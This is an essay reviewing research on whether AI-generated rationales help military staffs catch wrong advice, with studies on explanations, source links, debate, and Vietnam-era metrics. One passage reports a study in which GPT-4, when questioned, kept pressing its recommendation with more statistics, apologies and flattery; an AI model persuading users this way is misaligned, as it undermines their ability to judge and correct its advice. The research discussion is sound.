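> An attack across the river within 48 hours is likely. A drone filmed bridging trucks near the northern crossing on Tuesday, but a patrol later found them empty. The report of growing ammunition stocks is five days old. This estimate assumes the radio silence is deliberate. If a power failure caused it, the case for an attack is much weaker. An exercise could also explain the movements. Fuel convoys heading for the river would make an attack more likely.

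Almost every sentence in this rationale gives someone a way to object. The case for written rationales depends on rationales like this one, and a staff could instruct a language model to write them. But a model can fill in these headings fluently and still name a harmless assumption while missing the one that matters.

Written reasons are not enough for human readers either. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was a long written argument. It claimed, among other things, that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department disagreed, and the estimate recorded their dissent. A bare probability that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme would have given them no claim this specific to dispute. But the majority kept its conclusion, which was wrong.

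The Pentagon has also wanted AI to give reasons. From 2017 to 2021, its research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI, funding systems that could show users why they had reached an answer, so that users would know when to trust them. Many of the explanations took forms other than prose, such as heat maps marking the parts of a photograph that had most affected the answer. Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers wrote that explanations had been more helpful when the AI was wrong, as defenders of rationales would expect, but this finding came from only some of the projects.

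In February 2020 the Defense Department also adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is traceability, which means that the people concerned should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data sources. This principle covers how developers build and document a system. Written reasons for a particular recommendation, even good ones, are neither required nor enough to meet it.

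### Experiments with agent transparency

The best military evidence comes from experiments on agent transparency. Many use a 2014 model by Chen and colleagues that divides what a display can show into three levels. In the river case, Level 1 would be the plan to move the reserve tonight. Level 2 adds the reasoning, such as the four signs and their weights. Level 3 adds what the aid expects to happen, such as the reserve arriving by dawn and leaving the town to the south uncovered, and how sure it is.

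*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the three levels on people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. At each level, the agent was wrong on three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. As the display showed more, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their response times and workload didn't increase. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) gives a similar account of user tests with displays for infantry working with a ground robot, although that account comes from the displays' designers.

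People can perform better overall without catching more of the bad plans. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), part of a series of experiments by Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues, counts responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. An automated aid called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right three times in four.

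For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of every adjustment it had made. If the Recommender failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but appeared on the map. The fuller display exposed mistakes in much the same way as the false sentence about the quarry did.

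Even so, the students did not reject wrong advice more often with the fuller display. They accepted right advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

Discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, can improve even when people catch no more errors, because the measure also depends on how often they accept right advice. This measure, called d′, converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. If an operator accepts 75 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice, d′ is 0.674 − (−0.253), or 0.927. If the operator starts accepting 85 percent of right advice and still accepts 40 percent of wrong advice, d′ rises to 1.289.

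This result should reassure anyone worried about staffs rejecting sound advice, but it only weakly supports the claim that visible reasoning exposes mistakes. The researchers had also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the correct recommendations, so students couldn't do well by rejecting advice whenever they saw something wrong. That difficulty also exists in real staff work, and it may be one reason the fuller display didn't lead to more rejections.

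About half of the students in the experiment also saw a bare confidence rating with each recommendation, either "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent). The rating made no overall difference to how well they used the advice. When it was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Seeing the reasoning, unlike seeing the rating, helped students tell right advice from wrong, which is the best evidence in these studies for preferring reasons to a number.

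Reviews of the research generally find that transparency helps people use automated advice more accurately without taking more time or effort, but individual results vary. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the automation was before each block of missions. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected the automation to be unreliable, but not when they expected it to be reliable. They may not have looked closely at the reasoning unless they already expected mistakes. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that participants given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

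These displays used tables, symbols, graphs and a few set phrases rather than free prose. They were short, and each item stayed in the same place from one mission to the next. An operator who knows the layout can notice a missing rain symbol more easily than a fact missing from a paragraph. The Recommender's graphs also came from its own calculations, so they reflected how it reached its recommendations, which a language model's stated reasons may not do. The displays are closer to the weighted list than to a generated rationale, so they can't show that prose would work as well.

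### Explanations that people turn down

Reasons also let people combine a model's advice with something that only they know. Without seeing the model's reasons, an officer who has read the patrol's report about the empty trucks can't tell whether it casts doubt on the figure of 0.78. The figure is too high if it depends heavily on the bridging equipment, but if the model never counted the equipment, the report doesn't show that the model misread anything.

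Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people recognize the value of reasons here. An AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 percent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. It rose only when they were guided through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7 percent.

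In Chan's main experiment, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real loans of $10,000. About 80 percent chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. When their bonus depended on repayment, participants were more eager to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they had heard that the explanations might involve race and gender. In one version, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on the outcome. The effect faded when Chan hid the demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial.

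Explanations affected decisions when people saw them. Participants who learned that the AI had penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it. This supports providing explanations, but it also means people may avoid explanations that could force them to change a decision they like. A general's staff could have a similar motive once the general has announced a plan.

Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that Chan recruited the 2,512 participants online, and they were not under a commander's orders. The explanations showed which factors had driven a score but did not give a full argument. Still, the results are a reason not to hide explanations behind a button marked "explain". A rationale that appears automatically avoids that problem, although people can still ignore it.

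### Asking the model more questions

Unlike a bare number, a language model can answer follow-up questions. An officer who doubts the paragraph about the river can ask where the bridging report came from, how old the ammunition report is, and what would explain the same signs if the brigade were staying put. This may be the most attractive part of the case for rationales, but the evidence for it is poor.

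Before their larger experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. The participants then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three, though in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, with little connection to whether their answers had changed.

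The three corrections are a fair share of what was possible, because participants had got only about a dozen questions wrong in the first round. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. But checking sources seems to have helped more than questioning. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. With 16 people, these numbers are only suggestive.

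A written rationale lets readers ask specific questions, but it also leaves them feeling less need to ask. In the experiment with 308 people, participants were less likely to write a follow-up question when the answer came with an explanation, sources, or both.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of questioning. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications on their own, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time and could change their answers. Some saw only the advice, others could also explore explanations on a dashboard of charts, and another group could question a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. When a participant had been right and the AI was wrong, people who saw only the advice kept their right answer 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 29 percent for the dashboard group and 11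 percent for the chatbot group.

The chatbot group also took 62 minutes on average, against 22 for people who saw only the advice, and was about as accurate. It was worse than the dashboard group at identifying which facts had influenced the AI's recommendations. These results count against conversation, but each person saw only about three wrong recommendations. The questions also concerned how a statistical model weighed things like income and credit history, so nobody could catch the chatbot in a false claim about the world, the way the engineer caught the false claim about the quarry.

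A model may also defend its recommendation when a user questions it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, by Walsh, describes a study by researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a choice is not a fault. The logs also can't show whether the consultants would have accepted fewer bad recommendations if they had asked no questions.

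*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports how people worked with a chatbot whose responses contained planted false information. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the false information. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the response. This is a correlation, and the heavy users who asked follow-up questions may have been seeking reassurance.

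Having the AI question its users may work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer improved their ability to spot flawed claims. A staff aid could ask the engineer whether the road to the quarry is open, instead of waiting for the engineer to mention it.

None of these studies can settle whether follow-up questions expose errors or just produce more persuasive text. An adequate experiment would give officers the same mix of right and wrong rationales, let a random half of them question the model, and compare how much right and wrong advice each half accepted. It would also need a current model, since the systems in the Kim, He and consultants' studies are all at least two years old. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest question to ask a model is one whose answer an officer can check elsewhere, such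 as which unit filed the bridging report and when.

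## The case that the cost of checking matters more than the form

An officer can find out in five minutes which unit filed a bridging report, but may have to wait to see whether the brigade will attack. People who hold the third view think differences like this matter more than the form of the advice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. A written rationale then helps them catch errors only if it makes checking much easier than doing the work themselves, and a bare number linked to its inputs could help in the same way.

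Suppose, hypothetically, that one in five of an aid's supply plans is wrong, and a wrong plan takes ten hours to fix. Reworking a plan from scratch takes four hours and catches nine in ten mistakes, so it saves an average of only 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 hours of fixing. An officer who cares only about time will therefore accept the plan unchecked. If the aid also lists the bridges on each route, the officer can compare the list with the engineers' map in ten minutes. This catches only six in ten mistakes, but it saves an average of 1.2 hours, so the officer will check. Officers also have more reason to check when mistakes are more serious. If a wrong plan took more than about 22 hours to fix, even reworking each plan from scratch would save time on average.

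### Checking a path through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this account with 731 people recruited online. Each participant had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either as a highlighted line or as written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

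In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted line made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It made no clear difference in the medium mazes either, although the researchers had predicted one. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Checking whether the line crosses a wall is far less work than searching a grid of 2,500 squares.

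The second experiment added 170 people who got the written directions. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted line. At every size, they did about as badly as people who saw no path. The directions described the same path, with the same illegal step through a wall, but finding that step took roughly as much work as solving the maze, because readers had to match each word to a square without losing their place.

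This result is better evidence that people miss an error in front of them when finding it is tedious than it is evidence against prose. The directions were a long list of moves, with no argument and no claims that a reader might happen to know were false, and they didn't make people trust the AI more. The result also shows that form can matter a great deal by changing how much work checking takes. A route through a maze is easy to check in a picture, while a claim about a bridging company may be easier to check in a sentence with a place and a date.

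The remaining experiments varied the costs and benefits further:

- With 31 new participants, the researchers made errors in the largest mazes more obvious. In one display the line stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing it. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw it.
- With 114 people, they paid 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher.
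- With 76 people, they measured how much pay participants would give up for an easier version of the task. People valued help with a highlighted line about 19 credits (out of 100) more than help with written directions, and the line was worth about 17 credits more to them in medium mazes than in small ones.

The mazes suit the theory unusually well because every wrong path broke a rule that anyone could see, whereas a rationale for a wrong military forecast may break no rule. The theory is also flexible enough to explain away a failed prediction. When the highlighted line did not help in the medium mazes, the researchers suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. Unless someone measures beforehand how much effort checking takes, as the last experiment began to do, almost any result can fit the theory. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023),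 Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and that they may need to build some.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their model is a mathematical problem that, like a sudoku, takes a long time to solve but little time to check, with the AI doing the solving and the person doing the checking.

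Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can tell when it is right. Suppose a person sorts images correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI does so only 10 percent of the time, but the AI's explanations always let the person tell whether its answer is right. The person accepts the correct answers and sorts the other images alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent.

Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published results on whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five cases they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and the combination did better in all five. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three so did people who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

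Four of the five successes involved written rationales, but so did three of the other 24 results, so being in prose did not determine whether an explanation worked. This is fairly good evidence for the third view. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, and knowing that an explanation had worked may have made them more likely to call it checkable.

The same kind of explanation can be easy to verify in one task and useless in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still have hated the film. The reader has to read the whole review to find out, which was the original task.

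Another of their examples is closer to a commander's problem. An AI marks one of three maze exits as the nearest and draws the path to it. A reader can confirm that the path is legal, but must see the paths to the other two exits to confirm that it is the shortest. A rationale for a single course of action has the same weakness. It may show that moving the reserve tonight is feasible, but not that it is better than waiting until morning.

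Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether a person can verify the answer. This is a sound reply to part of the worry about unfaithful reasons, but it doesn't cover the case where the forecast merely followed the general's own guess. In that case, an officer could confirm the reasons but not the conclusion.

Nobody can verify tonight that an attack will come tomorrow. Fok and Weld accept this limit, and because of it they object to defining overreliance as following advice that turns out to be wrong. If the 0.78 is well calibrated, no attack will come on 22 occasions in 100, and a commander who moved the reserve on those occasions may still have decided well. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever party, human or AI, was more likely to be right. This test is fairer for forecasts, but it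 requires a track record for both the aid and the staff.

### Easy decisions and hard ones

In the mazes, explanations helped with the hardest problems. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with a different kind of difficulty. At LMU Munich, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion.

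The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. The score runs from 0, when everyone chooses the same profession, to 1, when choices are spread evenly over all five. The biographies ranged from 0.10, where about 92 percent of people agreed on an answer, to 0.66, where about 47 percent did.

Zhang and colleagues tested highlighted words rather than written reasons. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted the AI's wrong answer less often than people who saw only the answer. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers. This reversal is uncertain because the change in effect with difficulty was only just significant for acceptance (p = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118).

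A hard maze has one clear answer that takes a lot of work to find. A biography is hard when the evidence fits more than one profession, though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer can't verify the AI's answer because they have nothing to compare it with.

Some staff work is hard to do but easy to check, and some is hard to do and hard to check. Scheduling 40 convoys over damaged roads so that no two meet on a narrow bridge could take a planner hours, but a clerk can check the finished schedule for clashes. A judgment about whether a brigade is preparing an attack or an exercise is much harder to check. A commander would probably want help with that question most, but it is also where explanations are least likely to expose a mistake.

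An aid can still make parts of such a question easier to check by showing where the bridging trucks were, who saw them and when. Finding the trucks empty would tell an officer something important, but even after confirming every fact, the officer would still have to judge what the enemy intends. High stakes should also encourage checking, as higher pay did in the mazes, but when time is short, each check uses time the officer needs for other work.

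One result from Munich doesn't fit the cost-benefit account well. Even on the easiest biographies, where most people already knew the answer and checking took almost no effort, a wrong AI suggestion made participants more likely to choose the wrong profession than having no AI. Yet their reports of how much they had considered the AI hardly changed with difficulty or with the highlights, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the influence was unconscious. If so, making checks easy isn't always enough, and some people also need to be prompted to check.

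### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to provide that push is to have people think about the problem before they can use the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four and gave figures to support its suggested replacements.

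Some participants saw the suggestion and figures immediately. A second group had to choose first and could then revise, a third had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a fourth saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled the last three groups for their main comparison.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time and the right one 8 percent of the time. With the obstacles, those figures were 48 and 27 percent. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, so the obstacles only partly offset the harm from the wrong advice. Overreliance for the full decision, including the replacement, fell from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance.

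The obstacles did not improve overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 56 percent of the time without them and 57 percent with them. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, those totals imply that accuracy on its correct suggestions fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. That loss may be acceptable for a decision as serious as committing the reserve.

The experiment also found no significant difference between the three obstacles, so it supports making people think first but doesn't show that judging first is the best way to do it. Participants performed best on the AI's errors when using the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit for the full decision was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

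Judging first takes little extra work for a staff that already has its own estimate. The intelligence officer writes down a probability before opening the aid, and a large gap between that number and the aid's is a reason to look closer. If the staff bought the aid to avoid making an estimate, judging first uses up the time the aid was supposed to save.

### Source links and visible contradictions

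Kim and colleagues tested a cheaper measure. In their 308-person experiment, some of the chatbot's answers came with three clickable sources, with or without an explanation. The percentages of right and wrong answers that people accepted were:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
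| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

People often accepted the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links alone led to the fewest accepted errors, ten points below the bare answer, and also helped people accept right answers. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

Adding an explanation to the links may still be worthwhile. If the same rates held for an aid that was right nine times in ten, users given both would accept about 5.9 more right answers and about 0.9 more wrong ones per 100 answers than users given links alone. Links alone would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

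Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on the links, and 45 clicked every time they had the chance. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were still right only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long over each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap in accuracy may be because more careful people clicked.

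A contradiction inside an explanation is even easier to check, because the reader doesn't need another source. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at just under half. People accepted wrong answers with contradictions like this 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained these accidental contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect.

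Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them, much as the blue line marked the wall in the maze. For a staff, the more useful contradictions to highlight are those between the aid's claim and a report elsewhere in the system. For example, a program that compared dates could flag a claim that ammunition stocks have grown since Monday if it rested on a report from the previous Friday. None of the chatbot's correct explanations contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often highlighting would lead people to reject good advice because of a harmless slip.

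### Arguments for and against

A reader who gets only one side of a case has to find the other side alone. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) tested having a model give both sides. Their 80 participants judged whether claims were true, with about 16 people using each kind of help. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. This overreliance fell when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

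Even then, they did not do significantly better than people who had only the search results, and combining search results with explanations was no better than search results alone. The groups were small, and the models are three years old. In Kim and colleagues' newer and larger experiment, which used answers from GPT-4o, sources also helped people catch errors more than explanations did.

Debate takes the idea further by having two models argue for different answers before a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a single adviser, called a consultant, arguing for one answer that might be wrong. Judges chose the correct answer more often after a debate. Accuracy after debates reached 75.6 percent with stronger language models as judges and 92.5 percent with an expert judge.

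The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. With a single consultant, this made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so added persuasiveness helps the case for wrong answers more. With two debaters, however, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

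This matters because models are still becoming more persuasive. As they do, a staff that reads only one rationale may catch fewer errors, and reading two opposing ones may help it catch more. However, the accuracy figures above come from AI judges, and people may respond differently to a long exchange. Debate also works best when one side can expose a false statement by the other. Two models arguing about the brigade may not have that chance, because both could cite accurate reports and disagree only about what the enemy intends.

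### Support that adapts to the user

These formats give every officer the same kind of help on every decision, while the most recent work tries to vary it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system that chooses among four options for each decision: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation without a recommendation, or help on request. The system uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns from past results which choices lead to the outcome its designers want, which could be a correct decision or a person who knows more afterward.

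In 2026, Buçinca and her colleagues published two larger experiments with this approach, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*. Participants (316 in one, 964 in the other) chose exercise prescriptions for fictional patients. The system took into account each person's skill and enjoyment of thinking, and the AI's confidence in its answer. When the researchers trained it to maximize accuracy, people made better decisions than with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than people or the AI working alone.

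The US Office of Naval Research funded part of the research, so there is some military interest in it. But the AlphaGalileo press release does not state how large the improvements were or give separate figures for right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether people caught more errors.

A system like this also has to learn from many decisions with known outcomes. That is feasible for maintenance or supply, where a staff makes thousands of similar decisions a year. It would be much harder for attacks by enemy brigades. Some commanders would also object to software that controls when they see its recommendation, even if withholding it improved their judgement.

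### When the checks are themselves wrong

The fluency that makes a rationale persuasive can also undermine these remedies. Kim and colleagues used real sources that were mostly accurate, so their results show links at their best. They cite earlier work which found that AI search tools often made statements their sources did not support, and that ChatGPT invented medical references. Links also reassure people who don't read them. When wrong answers came without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although most never clicked. Three links may also lead back to the same patrol, and an officer in a hurry could count them as three sources.

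Counter-arguments have a similar weakness. A language model can write one against almost any conclusion, so the existence of one is not evidence that the conclusion is wrong. If the model has never received the patrol's report, both the argument and the counter-argument will omit it. Reading two well-written paragraphs instead of one could then make the commander more confident that the staff has considered everything.

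Requiring effort takes time, and people dislike it and can evade it. For example, an officer who must enter an estimate before seeing the aid's can type 0.5 every time.

Defenders of the third view can reply that a bad link is at least easy to expose. An officer who opens it will see that the report doesn't exist or concerns another brigade, whereas refuting an unsourced sentence means searching for evidence. This reply is persuasive for links if someone opens them, and a commander can assign an officer to do so. It is weaker for counter-arguments, which take as much work to check as the original argument. That is a reason to prefer links and flagged contradictions, and to get counter-arguments from a person with other information.

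### The brigade forecast in a cheaper form

The aid's paragraph about the river could become two screens. The first asks for the officer's own judgement:

> Will the enemy brigade attack across the river within 48 hours? Enter a probability and the report you rely on most. The aid's estimate will then appear.

The second gives the aid's estimate, with a link from each report to the original:

> Estimate: 0.78. If the bridging equipment does not count: 0.51.

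| Sign, and its share of the 0.78 | Latest report | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging equipment, 0.27 | Drone film, Tuesday 14:10. CONFLICT: patrol found the trucks empty, Wednesday 06:30 | Call the patrol's company: 5 minutes |
| Ammunition stocks, 0.24 | One report, last Friday. CONFLICT: too old to show growth since Monday | Request a drone flight: 3 hours |
| Radio silence, 0.14 | Signals log, since Tuesday 22:00 | Ask whether the area has power: 10 minutes |
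| Drone flights over the crossings, 0.13 | Two sightings, Wednesday | Compare with last month's log: 15 minutes |

> The intelligence section's case against is that an exercise would look the same so far, and nobody has reported fuel convoys heading for the river.

This version drops most of the prose because explanations weakened the protection that links gave in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It is closer to the weighted list of four signs than to the original rationale. It also omits the recommendation to move the reserve, which depends on more than the forecast. The combination of features is a reasonable guess, because the experiments tested them separately and on much simpler tasks. An officer with half an hour could make every check except the drone flight, and would probably start with the patrol.

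## Did anyone question the bare numbers?

The worry about AI-written explanations rests partly on a belief that officers could see through a bad score more easily than they will see through a bad paragraph. Testing that belief requires asking separately whether a sceptic could have questioned a score, whether anyone did, and whether a commander acted on the doubt. A score could be open to question without anyone questioning it or a commander acting on the doubt.

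People can question a number more easily if it comes with a stated rule for producing it, named inputs, repeatable arithmetic, and a record over time to compare with events. The weighted version of the river forecast has the first three. A bare 0.78 can have only the last, and only if someone has kept the record.

The cases below come from the Vietnam War, a Soviet warning programme of the 1980s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Historians and investigators studied them because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often numbers misled commanders.

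### Letter grades for hamlets

In January 1967 the US mission in Saigon began the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Each month the American adviser in each district filled out a worksheet for every hamlet there, grading it from A to E on 18 items. Half the items covered security, such as Viet Cong military activity, and half covered development, such as schools and health care. The average of the 18 grades was the hamlet's overall grade. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled the national figures.

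The rule was simple enough for anyone with the worksheet to criticise. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with a D on all nine security items and a B on all nine development items averages (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, which is a C. Officials usually described people in A, B and C hamlets as living in relative security, so that description would have covered this hamlet despite its D on every security item. An official in Washington who saw only the national percentage could not have seen the problem.

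The military command wanted an outsider to test the system, and the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) visited 40 district advisory teams and sent Saigon students to interview villagers. They then compared the advisers' ratings with those of residents, hamlet chiefs and the team's own analysts. They called the system "basically sound" for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district. They found it reasonably reliable on security trends and less clearly so on development, and they considered some items questionable as a guide to any single hamlet. Advisers who knew Vietnamese gave more reliable ratings. The team found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings.

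Pool and colleagues said they had measured reliability (whether different observers agreed), not validity (whether the observers were right). An adviser and a hamlet chief can agree that a hamlet is quiet when the guerrillas are only waiting. The fieldwork began in August 1967, five months before the Tet offensive, in which communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. Shortly before Tet, about two-thirds of the population lived in hamlets graded as relatively secure, and afterwards about 60 percent did. The grades therefore fell after the offensive but gave little warning of it.

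The study also found a weakness in the ratings as a record of change over time. Advisers changed the most ratings at the beginning and in the middle of their tours, so a rise from C to B could mean that the hamlet was safer or that a new adviser saw it differently. Pool and colleagues proposed marking changes of the second kind with an asterisk. They also recommended that superiors reward candour more than progress, and that advisers should not have to justify a changed rating to anyone above them. These recommendations suggest that the system was under pressure to show success, even if that pressure had not yet affected the grades.

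The criticism had some effect. By 1970 a revised version asked advisers a fixed set of questions, and a computer worked out the grades. ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists a program for a "Bayesian Score". A Bayesian method starts with a probability for each possible grade and adjusts all of them after every answer. This made it harder for an adviser to aim for a particular grade, but it also made the grade harder to check, since few advisers could repeat the calculation by hand.

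Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, calls the system "highly controversial at the time", but its ratings had some value. Decades later, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them to study killings of civilians and found that the violence varied with how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories had predicted. Random ratings would probably not have produced that pattern.

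### The body count and the enemy-strength dispute

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could judge progress by how much of France they held. Vietnam had no front line, and the enemy could control an area a week after losing a battle there. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Washington gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, several goals, including killing or disabling enemy troops as fast as the enemy could field them. A staff can't tell whether it is meeting that goal without counting both the enemy's dead and its living troops.

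Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, calls it an "inaccurate simplification" to say that the Army judged the war by the body count alone. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point, and describes the hamlet grades as one of dozens of reporting systems that fed the mainframes in Saigon. But these systems favoured things that were easy to count. A HistoryNet review of Daddis's later book says that bodies, operations, artillery shells and ambushes were counted whether or not they showed progress. During Operation Attleboro, which Daddis describes, US gunners fired more than 14,000 rounds in one day. On another day, the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties, with one of their own men killed and 23 wounded. The commander was very pleased with the results, although Daddis considers the gains short-lived.

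Headquarters could repeat the addition behind a body count but not the count itself, because the unit that reported the bodies had usually moved on. This made the body count harder to question than its simple method suggests, and the unit's officers had a reason to report more. Small errors could change whether the enemy appeared to be shrinking or growing. Suppose units report 10,000 enemy dead in a month when the enemy gains 8,000 men. The enemy appears to have shrunk by 2,000. If a quarter of the reported dead were civilians or invented, the enemy lost only 7,500 men and grew by 500.

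Many commanders knew that the figures were poor. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). About six in ten said that the body count was often inflated, and only about 2 percent considered it a valid measure of progress. The survey is good evidence that experienced officers can distrust a bare number, though some of them may have become more sceptical once the war was lost. It offers little evidence that their distrust protected anyone, because they answered anonymously and after the fighting, and during the war many of them had headed organisations that collected the figures and passed them up the chain of command.

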